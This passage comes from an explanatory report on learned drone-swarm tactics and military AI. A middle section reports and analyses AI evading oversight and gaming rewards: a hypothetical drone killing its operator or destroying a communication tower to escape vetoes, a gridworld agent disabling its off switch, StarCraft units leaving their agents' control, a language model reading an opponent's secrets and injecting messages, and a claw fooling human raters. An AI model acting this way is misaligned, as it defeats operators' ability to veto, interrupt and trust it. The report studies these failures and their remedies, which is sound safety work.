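plus a constant term that holds the drone up against gravity. $R$ and $V$ are the target's position and velocity relative to the pursuer, and $\omega$ is the rate at which the line between them rotates. The researchers set $N$ to 5. Suppose the gap is closing at 4 metres per second and the line of sight is rotating at 0.1 radians per second. The first term then accelerates the pursuer sideways at $5\times4\times0.1=2$ metres per second squared. The last term, $a_{\perp}$, makes this the "augmented" version of the rule. It adds the part of the target's own acceleration that lies across the line of sight, so the pursuer responds as soon as the target starts to swerve.

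The rule barely works when both drones are almost still. The pursuers therefore use pure pursuit below a closing speed of 2 metres per second, accelerating towards the target's current position and adjusting their velocity to match the target's.

Neither rule takes teammates into account. Each pursuer has information only about itself and its assigned target. The evaders have information on the position, velocity and orientation of every drone, which drones are still in play, and which pursuer is chasing which evader. A real attacker would have to work out the pursuers' targets by watching them.

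### What the evaders learned

Both evaders run the same policy, which the researchers trained with a shared team reward and a critic that had information about the whole game. Sandia describes the learned part as a guidance module that sets a path for an ordinary control module to follow. In the paper, the network works at a slightly lower level. It outputs the drone's tilt and turn angles and its total thrust, and a conventional controller works out how to drive the motors. Unlike the policy of Batra and colleagues, which set the thrust of each motor itself, Sandia's policy did not have to learn to stay upright, and engineers could cap how far it tilted the drone.

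In the two-against-two game, the evading team earns 30 points for each evader that reaches the goal and 10 for each pursuer that crashes into the other. It loses 2.5 points for each evader that hits its partner and 5 for each one that leaves the arena. A captured evader can no longer earn its 30 points, but the team loses no points for the capture itself. With four drones on each side, the researchers added a penalty of 30 points per capture because it made training faster, but the size of this penalty also affects how readily the team will sacrifice a member.

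The researchers compared the full training with two weaker versions. In one, a single evader practised against a single pursuer. In the other, the evaders practised reaching the goal with no pursuers. The table gives the share of evaders that reached the goal in simulation.

| How the evaders trained | 2 v 2, pure pursuit | 2 v 2, augmented proportional navigation | 4 v 4, pure pursuit | 4 v 4, augmented proportional navigation |
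|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team against team | 96.5% | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| One against one | 23% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| No pursuers | 14% | 11% | 6% | 8% |

Evaders that had learned only to fly to the goal, or to dodge one pursuer, usually failed. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from cooperation and not just from better flying. A hand-designed cooperative strategy from other researchers got 79% of evaders through in the two-against-two game with augmented proportional navigation. It took 8.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.1 for the learned policy.

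Teams of two evaders tried to make the pursuers collide quickly, while teams of four formed small clusters, circled the pursuers and turned abruptly, so that the pursuers bunched up and hit one another. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres, although training rewarded pursuer crashes and so favoured manoeuvres that caused them. Success against the better pursuit rule still fell to 54%, so the tactic of causing collisions did not carry over easily to larger teams, even in simulation.

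### Four real drones and a generous definition of a crash

The researchers then flew the two-against-two game with four Crazyflies. A motion-capture system tracked the drones, and computers on the ground ran both teams' software and radioed commands 50 times a second. The drones could fly no faster than about 1 metre per second. Radio bandwidth was also limited, and communication worked best when each team had its own radio. Sandia also lists effects that are hard to simulate fully, such as a draining battery and the wind from other drones.

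Llanes and colleagues changed the simulator's tilt and thrust limits to fit the hardware and retrained the policy. The pursuers still had much more thrust than the evaders but could now tilt less, about 9 degrees compared with 11, so their advantage was smaller than in the original game.

They also relaxed the rules in the evaders' favour for the real flight. Pursuers counted as crashed if they came within 50 centimetres of each other, up from 20 in the simulations, while a pursuer still had to come within 20 centimetres of an evader to catch it. The two pursuers started about 79 centimetres apart, so the evaders only had to draw them about 30 centimetres closer together. An evader could also arrive at the goal faster and stop further from its centre.

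Under these rules the evaders won. They first flew past the pursuers, led them into a collision and then went to the goal. The researchers noticed that the evaders drew the pursuers along by moving vertically, apparently exploiting the term in the formula that reacts to a target's acceleration. Llanes and colleagues judge the performance comparable to their simulations. However, they plot only one flight and give no success rate, so the experiment shows that the tactic can work on real drones but not how often.

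In a follow-up from June 2026, *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Llanes, Jensen and Coogan deal with part of the hardware problem by putting a conventional optimiser between the network and the drone. The network sets the aims and the weight given to each. The optimiser uses a model of the drone's physics to calculate the best commands for the next 40 milliseconds, and repeats the calculation every 20 milliseconds. The game no longer included a goal to reach, and the evaders won if both pursuers were out and at least one evader survived.

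Evaders that trained from completely random starting positions struggled to discover the tactic, even with a reward of 30 points for each pursuer crash. The researchers had to guide the policy to it through ten levels of difficulty, moving up a level once the evaders won 70% of their games. At first, the pursuers started in nearly fixed positions and counted as crashed when they came within 50 centimetres of each other. By the ninth level, they had to come within 20 centimetres.

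The new design tolerated changes to the drone better than a plain network did, which makes a policy less sensitive to errors in the simulated drone. The researchers made each evader up to 10 grams lighter or heavier than the 40.6-gram drone used in training, and the new design won at least as often as the plain network in every combination of weights. It took 162 hours to train, compared with 27 for the plain network. On real drones the flight paths resembled those in simulation, though Llanes and colleagues again give no success rate for the pursuit game. The pursuers still followed proportional navigation, now without the acceleration term, and the experiment did not vary how they behaved.

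### Hawks and doves at Beihang

The Beihang work became widely known through The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, published in January 2026. According to the article, the engineers observed how hawks select prey and "trained" defending drones to destroy the most vulnerable attackers, while the attackers learned to dodge like doves. In what the article calls a simulation, with five drones on each side, the defenders eliminated every attacker in 5.3 seconds. The engineers obtained a patent in April 2024.

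Beihang's own publications describe modelling the drones' behaviour on birds rather than training it. The paper behind the story is probably *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023) (Chinese uses one word for doves and pigeons). Its abstract describes a realistic model of how a drone flies, the same feature that an outside expert singled out for The Wall Street Journal. The researchers based the defenders' tactics on how hawks hunt and the attackers' equations on how pigeons fly home in a group. They then used the time an interception takes to calculate a "victory zone" for the game.

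An earlier patent application from Beihang University, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), shows in more detail how drones can choose tactics without learning them. Its inventors include Duan Haibin, the professor who led the hawk-and-dove simulation. In it, 50 red drones defend a base against 50 blue ones. The software builds a payoff matrix, a table of how well each red option does against each blue option, and solves it for the best mixture of options. An invented example illustrates this with two options per side, where the figures are the chance that the defenders stop the attack.

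| | Attackers fly straight in | Attackers circle round |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders stay near the base | 50% | 80% |
| Defenders fly out to meet them | 90% | 20% |

If the defenders always stay near the base, the attackers will fly straight in and succeed half the time. If the defenders always fly out, the attackers will circle round. The best plan is to choose at random, staying 70% of the time and flying out 30%, which stops 62% of attacks for any mixture of the two attacks in the table. A computer can calculate this immediately, without trial and error. The plan offers no guarantee against a third kind of attack that the engineers left out.

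Beihang's example ran in MATLAB, a standard program for technical computing, on an ordinary processor. A later paper, *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method imitating the pursuit evasion behavior* (2024), uses differential games, in which both sides adjust their movements continuously. The researchers look for a saddle point, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. They too tested the result in simulation.

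On this evidence, people designed the hawks' behaviour, partly by imitating birds and partly by solving equations, and it ran only in simulation. Neither the abstract of the 2023 paper nor that of the patent application mentions reinforcement learning or a real flight. The 2024 patent could contain a trained component, but the only hint of one in The Wall Street Journal's description is the word "trained". The 5.3 seconds is hard to interpret without the drones' speeds and starting distances. Sandia's simulated two-against-two games lasted about two seconds because the drones had so little distance to cover.

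### Patents, Atlas and the claim of 200 drones

Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told The Wall Street Journal that the hawk-and-dove work was a relatively minor advance, though one aimed at practical combat problems. He thinks the hard part is making such algorithms work on real aircraft, because drones cannot yet perceive one another well enough and have to rely on radio links that an enemy can jam. Neither experiment addressed this problem, since Sandia's cameras tracked every drone and a simulator already contains all the positions.

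The volume of Chinese research is much more striking than this one result. Chinese defence contractors, military institutes and military-linked universities have published at least 930 patent applications on swarm intelligence since the start of 2022, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The figure for the United States was about 60, and Chinese organisations had filed at least ten of those. The gap is strong evidence of Chinese interest but poor evidence of capability, since an applicant does not need a working swarm to file a patent. Much of the research adjusts algorithms based on the behaviour of ants, sheep, coyotes or whales, and the gains are so far theoretical.

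In 2024 China's state broadcaster also released footage of actual hardware, a truck called Swarm 1 that can launch up to 48 fixed-wing drones. Several trucks together could reportedly launch as many as 200, which would divide into groups for reconnaissance, strikes and deception. In March 2026 the broadcaster showed a system called Atlas. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes it as a Swarm-2 combat vehicle with a command vehicle and a support vehicle.

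BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* repeats a claim from the South China Morning Post that a single soldier can control 200 drones. The claim is plausible if "control" means giving the group an order and leaving the software to divide the work. A large number of drones is little evidence that they coordinate well. In 2015 one pilot at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones at once, but they could do little more than fly at a set distance from each other.

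The most useful evidence about learning is an assessment by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, which Liang summarises. CETC claims that China has fully mastered formation changes, route planning and task allocation for large groups of fixed-wing drones, but says that tactical innovation against an adversary is still being explored. Because CETC has an interest in promoting Chinese technology, its admission of a gap is more credible than its claims of success. CETC also claims that swarms have begun to improve through reinforcement learning and "adversarial iteration", but it is referring to Chinese swarms in general, not to Atlas.

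Neither Liang nor The Wall Street Journal reports any link between Beihang's tactics and Atlas. It is not publicly known whether the army has tested those tactics on aircraft, whether Atlas contains any learned coordination, or what its operators can change after launch.

### The opponent in the simulator

Both experiments share a weakness that better flight physics would not remove. Sandia's training looked for the policy settings $\theta$ that do best against one opponent $\mu$:

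$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,J(\theta,\mu)$$

This search rewards the policy only for doing well against the opponents it trains against. In Sandia's results, evaders trained against one pursuer did badly against two. The successful evaders relied on the pursuers ignoring each other, and they seem to have exploited one term in a formula.

That weakness in the pursuers would be easy to remove. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a programmed method in which pursuers are attracted to the evader and repelled by each other and the arena's edges. This repulsion might be enough to defeat Sandia's tactic, but Llanes and colleagues do not report testing the tactic against it. Their choice of pursuer was not unusual, though. The 2026 comparison also includes a fast form of proportional navigation for multi-rotor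 drones, which originally had no way to stop pursuers colliding because it was designed for a single pursuer. Beihang's result has a similar problem, because its hawks beat attackers that flew like pigeons, and a real enemy would have no reason to fly that way.

The usual remedy is self-play, in which both sides learn, so each faces an opponent that improves as it does. But training against only the newest opponent can make both sides cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always adapts to the opponent's latest habit moves from rock to paper to scissors and back, and never becomes harder to beat. Developers therefore keep a pool of older opponents to train against.

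In prioritised fictitious self-play, the training program picks an old opponent more often if the policy tends to lose to it. For example, if a policy wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three old opponents, and the program weights each opponent by how often the policy loses to it, the three will supply about 7%, 36% and 57% of the next games. The net-carrying drones trained this way. To isolate its effect, the researchers also trained some pursuers against only the latest evader, and others against a fixed evader that simply moved away from them. Geles and colleagues trained their racing drones against a varied pool of opponents, and the drones crashed far less often as a result. They attribute the brittleness of autonomous systems in shared spaces to training that ignores other actors or treats them as noise.

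Even very strong self-play can leave large gaps. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing itself, plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues stopped KataGo's training and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games, although it did not play Go well in any ordinary sense. Its most effective attack got KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then captured the ring. Human experts learned this attack and used it, unaided, to beat top programs.

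Simulated robots have shown the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to stop a two-legged runner from getting past. The opponent learned to collapse on the ground in odd positions, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The runner did better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it.

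Defences have so far been disappointing. Tseng and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three on Go programs: training on examples of the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new opponent trained specifically to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one. Go should be easier to defend than a drone swarm, because its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. A swarm has to cope with hidden information, damaged aircraft and an enemy who can bring new equipment.

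A written rule can be attacked in the same way. Sandia's evaders trained against a fixed opponent until they found a flaw in proportional navigation, just as the second program did with KataGo. An engineer can read the pursuit formula, see that it leaves out teammates and add a term for them. With a neural network, she can retrain and test again, but the Go results suggest that a variation of the same flaw may remain.

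The Go attackers also needed a copy of KataGo to practise against. An enemy who recovered a working drone might be able to extract the policy that the whole swarm shares and practise against it. Developers can look for flaws before an enemy does by freezing each version of a policy and training opponents to defeat it. If they find none, they have shown only that those particular opponents could not defeat the policy.

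## The 2023 story of a simulated drone that attacked its operator

Trained agents can exploit flaws in their reward as readily as flaws in an opponent's tactics. The best-known military example, a story about a drone that killed its operator to score more points, never happened, even in simulation. But a badly designed reward can create that incentive, and researchers have documented trained agents that exploited similar mistakes.

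### What Hamilton said, and the correction

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the Society's report of the event, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Hamilton describes a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because it earned points for destroying sites and the operator sometimes refused permission. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

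News outlets, including Vice (2023), reported this as a real simulated test. On 2 June the Society updated its report. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton now said he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told reporters that the Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" (Air Force Times, 2023).

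Stefanek also suggested that people had taken Hamilton's remarks out of context. That is hard to reconcile with the Society's report, which quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation", and his own explanation fits the quotation better. Hamilton said that "we've never run that experiment" and added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* raised the possibility that headquarters did not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base, but Hamilton would have known about one.

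### When removing the veto pays

Whether he is right depends on how the drone is scored. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes four of them. A drone that obeys earns 60 points, while one that first removes the veto can destroy all ten sites and earn 100. If the designer subtracts a penalty for removing the veto, obedience scores higher only when the penalty is more than 40 points.

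Obeying earns more than removing the veto only if the penalty exceeds the number of vetoes multiplied by the value of a site, so a more cautious operator requires a larger penalty. A penalty of 50 is enough here, but it is too small on a mission where the operator vetoes six sites, because obeying earns 40 and removing the veto earns 100 − 50 = 50.

A penalty also affects only the actions the designer specifies. In the table, the designer has put a penalty of 50 on killing the operator and has not thought of any other actions to penalise.

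| What the drone does | Score if strikes go ahead unless vetoed | Score if every strike needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator | 50 | −50 |
| Destroys the communication tower | 100 | 0 |
| Flies out of radio range | 100 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows a gap in Hamilton's story. If the drone needs a "yes" before each strike, it can't score after killing the operator who gives it. The War Zone asked about this at the time. The drone has an incentive to kill the operator only if silence counts as permission, as it does for a weapon with a human "on the loop", or for one that keeps attacking when jamming cuts its link.

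Hamilton also said that the system "started realising" that the operator stood in its way, but ordinary reinforcement learning makes an attack on the operator more likely only after a simulated drone has tried it by chance and scored better for it. Programmers would therefore have to include an operator whom the drone can hit, and make the vetoes stop when it does. A drone is much more likely to discover that it can escape the vetoes by flying out of radio range, since any simulator with a realistic radio already allows that.

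The general name for this problem is reward misspecification: the reward that the designer wrote, $R$, differs from what the designer wants, $R^*$. A reward is "hackable" if there are two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, for which

$$J_R(\pi_2)>J_R(\pi_1)\quad\text{but}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi_2)<J_{R^*}(\pi_1)$$

where $J$ is the expected total. In words, the second policy scores better and does worse. Most practical rewards are hackable to some degree, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

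### Paying for vetoed attacks

An obvious fix is to give a vetoed attack the same 10 points as a completed one. Obeying the veto and removing it then both earn 100 points, so even a small penalty or delay for removing it makes obeying the better choice.

However, this gives the drone an incentive to be vetoed. Suppose each real attack carries a one-in-five risk of losing the drone, and the designer deducts 20 points for each drone lost. A completed attack is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 points on average, while a vetoed one carries no risk and is worth the full 10. Training will favour proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse, such as ambulances, which the drone will attack if the veto fails to arrive.

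Awarding 6 points for a veto would remove the incentive in this example, but the designer would need to know how many points each cancelled attack would have earned. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on interrupting autonomous systems, raises the same objection to such awards. It also warns against hiding the off switch from the agent, because the agent may still learn that disabling the operator leads to longer runs and more reward.

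A better fix is to tie the points to the site instead of the message. In a simulator, the designer knows which four sites are off limits and can subtract 10 points for destroying any of them, whether or not a veto arrives. Obeying still earns 60, and removing the veto now earns 60 − 40 = 20. This works for refusals that the designer can predict, but armed forces also want an operator for the ones that nobody predicted.

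### An agent that learned to disable its off switch

The closest real experiment to Hamilton's story took place on a grid of squares. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had an agent walk to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. One square on the way had a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the end of the run. This interruption represented a human switching the agent off, and a button away from the direct route disabled it.

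*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reused the test, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12. An uninterrupted agent therefore earns 42 points by the direct route and 38 by the detour. A frozen agent loses about 100 points over a full run, so the direct route averages about −29 points, far less than the detour.

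Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow took no notice of the interruptions. Rainbow learns the value of each move from what happened after it. When an interruption replaced the agent's move, the researchers recorded the replacement, so the freeze did not count against the move the agent had chosen. They had to change their program slightly to do this, and they stress that the result depended on the change.

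The same paper notes that policy-gradient methods, which include A2C, are not safe to interrupt without modification. Proximal policy optimisation, which Batra and colleagues used for their swarm, is also a policy-gradient method. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers learning agents that people can interrupt one at a time. In a swarm with a shared reward, halting one drone lowers the score of all the others, so any of them could gain by preventing it.

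The incentive here is the same as in Hamilton's story, and ordinary training was enough to produce the behaviour. But the researchers had put the button within a few steps of an agent that could only move in four directions, so the experiment provides little evidence of how easily a drone would find an equivalent.

### Exploits in simulated combat

Combat teams in the video game StarCraft II come closer to a military swarm. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects accounts from the researchers involved, describes small battles in which a separate learning agent controlled each unit. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy, including its energy shields, some of which regenerate. The teams learned to let the shields recover and then shoot them down again, without destroying the enemy.

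There is a known way to avoid this particular mistake. Designers add intermediate rewards because an untrained agent almost never wins a whole battle. A 1999 result, which *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates, shows that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they take the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

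where $\phi$ is any score for how good a situation is, and $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a move. Let $\phi$ be minus the enemy's remaining health and shields, and ignore discounting. Shooting away 20 shield points earns 20, their recovery costs 20, and the cycle earns nothing. The method keeps intermediate rewards from adding new faults, but any fault in the main reward remains.

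In other StarCraft experiments, the teams left the area where the learning agents could control them. The game's built-in software then took over the units and fought well, so the reward went up. The researchers thought training was going to plan until they watched the battles. This documented case has the most direct military parallel, because a team changed who controlled it and scored better as a result. A drone that got more reward by flying out of its operator's radio range would be doing much the same. Still, this was a game, and the units had no human operator.

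An agent can also learn to exploit flaws in a simulated enemy. Dharna and colleagues describe one that practised the shooting game Doom inside a neural network trained to imitate the game. It found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, which would not have worked in the real game. A drone that trained against a poor model of an air-defence crew could learn a similar trick and be shot down on its first mission. That would waste drones but would not in itself endanger the operator.

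The example closest to a weapon is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 DARPA contest between simulated F-16 fighters. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment that rewarded agents for the damage they dealt. The Center for Public Integrity reported that an AI pilot in the contest attacked head-on and came within about 100 feet of a collision, although pilots in training must normally stay 500 feet apart. The simulator left out this safety "bubble", according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, so the AI broke no rule it had been given. Daniel "Animal" Javorsek, who managed the programme, told The Next Web (2020) that the AI might also have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact", but he did not identify one.

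Current language models can find such openings by reasoning, without millions of attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) includes a game in which two parties negotiate over two dollars. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a file containing its opponent's secret instructions, and found another that let it insert messages into what the opponent read. Hamilton's word "realising" fits such a model much better. The case only weakly resembles a weapon, since this was a text game that left the files within reach, and the small networks that fly drones can't reason this way. The resemblance would be stronger if an armed force let a language model plan for a swarm. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to exploit rewards in coding tasks later behaved in sabotage-like ways in some other tests, according to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026).

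### Can a policy reach its operator's link?

One reply to Hamilton's story is that a learned policy in present weapons software has no way to affect the link to its operator. Published designs support this. The agent built by Pope and colleagues controls only the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, and the Sandia drones' policy sets only tilt, turn and thrust. The policy in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) has a still narrower role, deciding which incoming drones to intercept first. Weapons makers publish few details, but the learned part of most fielded drones appears to be a recogniser, which has no control over the radio.

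But a policy that steers a drone can still affect the link, for example by flying the drone behind a hill. Researchers are also training policies to manage communications directly. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) describes a simulated swarm that learned to position itself to keep its links strong under jamming. The swarm performed best when collisions were allowed, and it avoided them once the researchers required final positions to be collision-free. Work listed in the survey *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses learning to choose radio channels and transmission power. If a policy trained to protect the link also earned points for strikes, its designer would again have to decide how many strikes a working link is worth.

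### Putting the veto outside the learned part

Designers can also take the decision away from the policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. On a drone, ordinary software could control the weapon and release it only with valid approval. Run-time assurance applies the same principle to flight by letting a simpler, checked system override the policy.

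A case on real hardware suggests that removing an action from a controller's options works better than penalising it. Dharna and colleagues recount how a learned controller kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. The engineers removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it instead of trying to work out a suitable penalty.

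This is a convincing answer to the story as Hamilton told it, because a drone that can't fire without its operator's approval gains nothing from killing the operator. But it doesn't settle what the weapon should do when the link fails. If the swarm holds fire whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. If it carries on, the left-hand column of the table applies again.

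A drone that needs approval can also gain reward by influencing what its operator sees. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the researchers had to add visual cues to help people judge depth. If a drone were rewarded in training when people approved targets based on its pictures, it could learn to choose camera angles that make a doubtful target look clear.

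### Finding the fault in simulation

Simulation is the right place for such faults to appear, because a StarCraft team that runs off the map harms nobody and the researchers can fix the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to record real task results separately from the reward, and to check whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce any behaviour that looks impossible.

However, exploits can take a long time to emerge, so a developer who stops watching early may miss them. In a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI published in 2019, simulated hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million rounds, and seekers needed another 75 million to learn to use ramps against the shelters, according to *AgentGarten* (2026). Later still, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

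Better training methods can also uncover scoring flaws that earlier ones missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. One trained agent succeeded 40% of the time by staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations. This made monsters change their appearance at random, and the scoring program accepted any neighbouring monster that looked like the Oracle. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms had not found this flaw. A weapon developer who adopts a stronger algorithm therefore can't rely on fault-free tests of the old one. Even many fault-free runs of the new one only limit how common a fault can be.

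A simulator also has to include the operator. Leaving the operator out does prevent training from teaching the policy to evade a veto, but it gives testers no evidence of what the drone does when a person tries to stop it mid-attack.

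## DARPA's plan for same-day transfer from simulation to robots

Finding faults in a simulator takes time, and the US military wants to use robots sooner after training them. DARPA's TIAMAT programme (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies) aims to adapt a trained robot to a new place or task within a day. Training a military machine in a detailed simulator can take months or years, according to DARPA's announcement inviting research teams to apply, *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023). Noorani and colleagues give the Air Force's 24-hour planning window as an example of a deadline too short for such training.

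TIAMAT tests its methods on a robot dog and a racing car rather than a swarm, and its competitions involve no weapons. But DARPA wants methods that work on many kinds of machine, which could include swarms. A swarm would be harder to predict if its behaviour could change overnight.

### Many crude simulators instead of one detailed one

The usual way to narrow the sim-to-real gap is to make the simulator more realistic. Alvaro Velasquez, the programme's manager at DARPA, thinks this can backfire, because a policy trained in one very detailed world adapts to that world's quirks. DARPA's example is a drone that moves from a dense city to the coast. If the drone has learned to navigate by, say, the corners of buildings, a more exact model of the city won't help it over open water.

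TIAMAT's hypothesis is that policies transfer faster if they train across many crude simulators and a few detailed ones, all sharing certain meanings. Crude simulators run quickly, so a policy can practise in a far wider variety of worlds in the same time. DARPA hopes the policy will learn what those worlds have in common instead of memorising one of them.

There is some evidence that crude simulators can be enough. Noorani and colleagues cite *Rethinking Sim2Real*, a 2023 paper on robot navigation by Joanne Truong and colleagues, which found that lower-fidelity simulation led to better transfer. In the University of Haifa's simulated drone experiments, training in a simple simulator with corrected physics usually worked better than training in a detailed one. However, the Haifa researchers had first measured how the two simulators differed for one type of drone. TIAMAT is meant for environments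 that nobody has modelled well, which is a much harder problem.

Domain randomisation also trains a policy in many worlds, but these are variations on a single simulator, and Noorani and colleagues object that such methods assume a small gap. One of the funded teams, at the University of Central Florida, trains for the worst case instead of the average. UCF reports a DARPA grant of $1.2 million for the work. In simplified form, the policy has to maximise

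$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J_\xi(\theta)\right]$$

where $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings, $J_\xi(\theta)$ is the expected reward under those settings, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of probability distributions that the engineers consider possible.

The earlier example of domain randomisation had a "fast" drone policy, which crashes if the motors respond too slowly, and a "gentle" one. Suppose the engineers know only that the longest delay has a probability between one in ten and one in three, and that the other two delays are equally likely. Across that range, the fast policy averages between 5 and 7.8 points, and the gentle one between 6 and 6.7. Worst-case training favours the gentle policy because its lowest average is 6, compared with 5 for the fast one. Like domain randomisation, worst-case training doesn't protect against a delay that the engineers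 left out.

### Semantic anchors

Noorani and colleagues call the shared meanings "semantic anchors": abstractions that stay the same when the surroundings change. Their example is a door. Doors vary a great deal in appearance, but they all provide access to something. A robot that has learned to enter rooms through doors in one simulator can use this anywhere, provided it can recognise a door. These invented examples show how two anchors might look in three settings:

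| Anchor | Simple grid world | Simulated house | Real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | A yellow square | A hinged panel in a wall | A tarpaulin hanging across an opening |
| Blocked route | A black square | A sofa in a corridor | A flooded track |

One simple way to build such a system is to split it into two parts:

$$z_t=f_i(o_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid z_t)$$

In world $i$, the translator $f_i$ turns the robot's observation $o_t$ into a short description $z_t$, such as "door ahead, route on the left blocked". The policy $\pi_\theta$ uses only this description to choose an action $a_t$, such as "go through the door". Engineers train one policy across all the simulators, each with its own translator. In a new place, they can keep the policy but need a new translator and a controller that can carry out the chosen action. Noorani and colleagues expect anchors to reduce the data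 needed for transfer significantly, because a set of logical rules is tiny compared with a model with billions of adjustable numbers.

An anchor can also describe a whole task. One example is a finite automaton, a chart of the task's stages and the events that lead from one to the next, such as reaching a door, opening it and searching the room. Researchers have used such charts to transfer learned behaviour between simulated grids, which is far easier than transferring it to a real robot.

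Anchors could help with human control because a person can read a description such as "door ahead", and users can define the anchors themselves. But a system may instead infer anchors from its observations or generate them with another learned model, in which case nobody has written down what they mean.

Military concepts are also harder to define than doors. DARPA's example of shared meaning is rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may open fire. These depend on judgments such as whether someone is acting with hostile intent. If a translator trained in one country labels farmers carrying tools in another as armed men, the policy will apply the rules for armed men to those farmers.

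### Perception, planning, control and the way back

Anchors have to work for each layer of the robot's software. In the perception layer, a robot may misread a road sign because its colour or shape differs from the simulated one, or fail to recognise an object that is damaged or half hidden. Under TIAMAT, perception must handle large changes of environment, such as training in a desert and then working in a forest.

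Planning transfer means choosing a sensible course of action when events differ from the simulation, for example by finding another route when a barrier blocks the first. The task can also change. Someone might tell the robot in ordinary language to search a disaster scene and report the location of every injured person wearing a blue shirt.

Control transfer covers physical skills such as staying upright in mud or holding a course in turbulence. Anchors probably help least with these skills, because a robot dog that recognises mud still has to work out how hard to push with each leg, and the label "mud" doesn't contain that information. The University of Michigan team keeps a large model with general knowledge and adds a smaller one to compensate for the differences between training and the real setting.

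Data also goes back from the robot to the simulators, a process that Noorani and colleagues call refinement. If a robot dog crosses a muddy patch in 3 seconds in a simulator but takes 12 in reality, engineers can correct the crossing time without simulating the mud realistically. In the next round of training, the policy learns to choose a dry path that takes 8 seconds.

### Two competitions and no public results

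DARPA divided TIAMAT into two 18-month phases, each with a competition. Teams first move policies between simulators, then from simulators to real machines. In 2023, DARPA planned to start with six teams and keep three after the first competition. By March 2025, Noorani and colleagues counted 14 teams, though they named only 13 lead institutions. In August 2026, DARPA's programme page, *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, no longer mentioned cutting teams.

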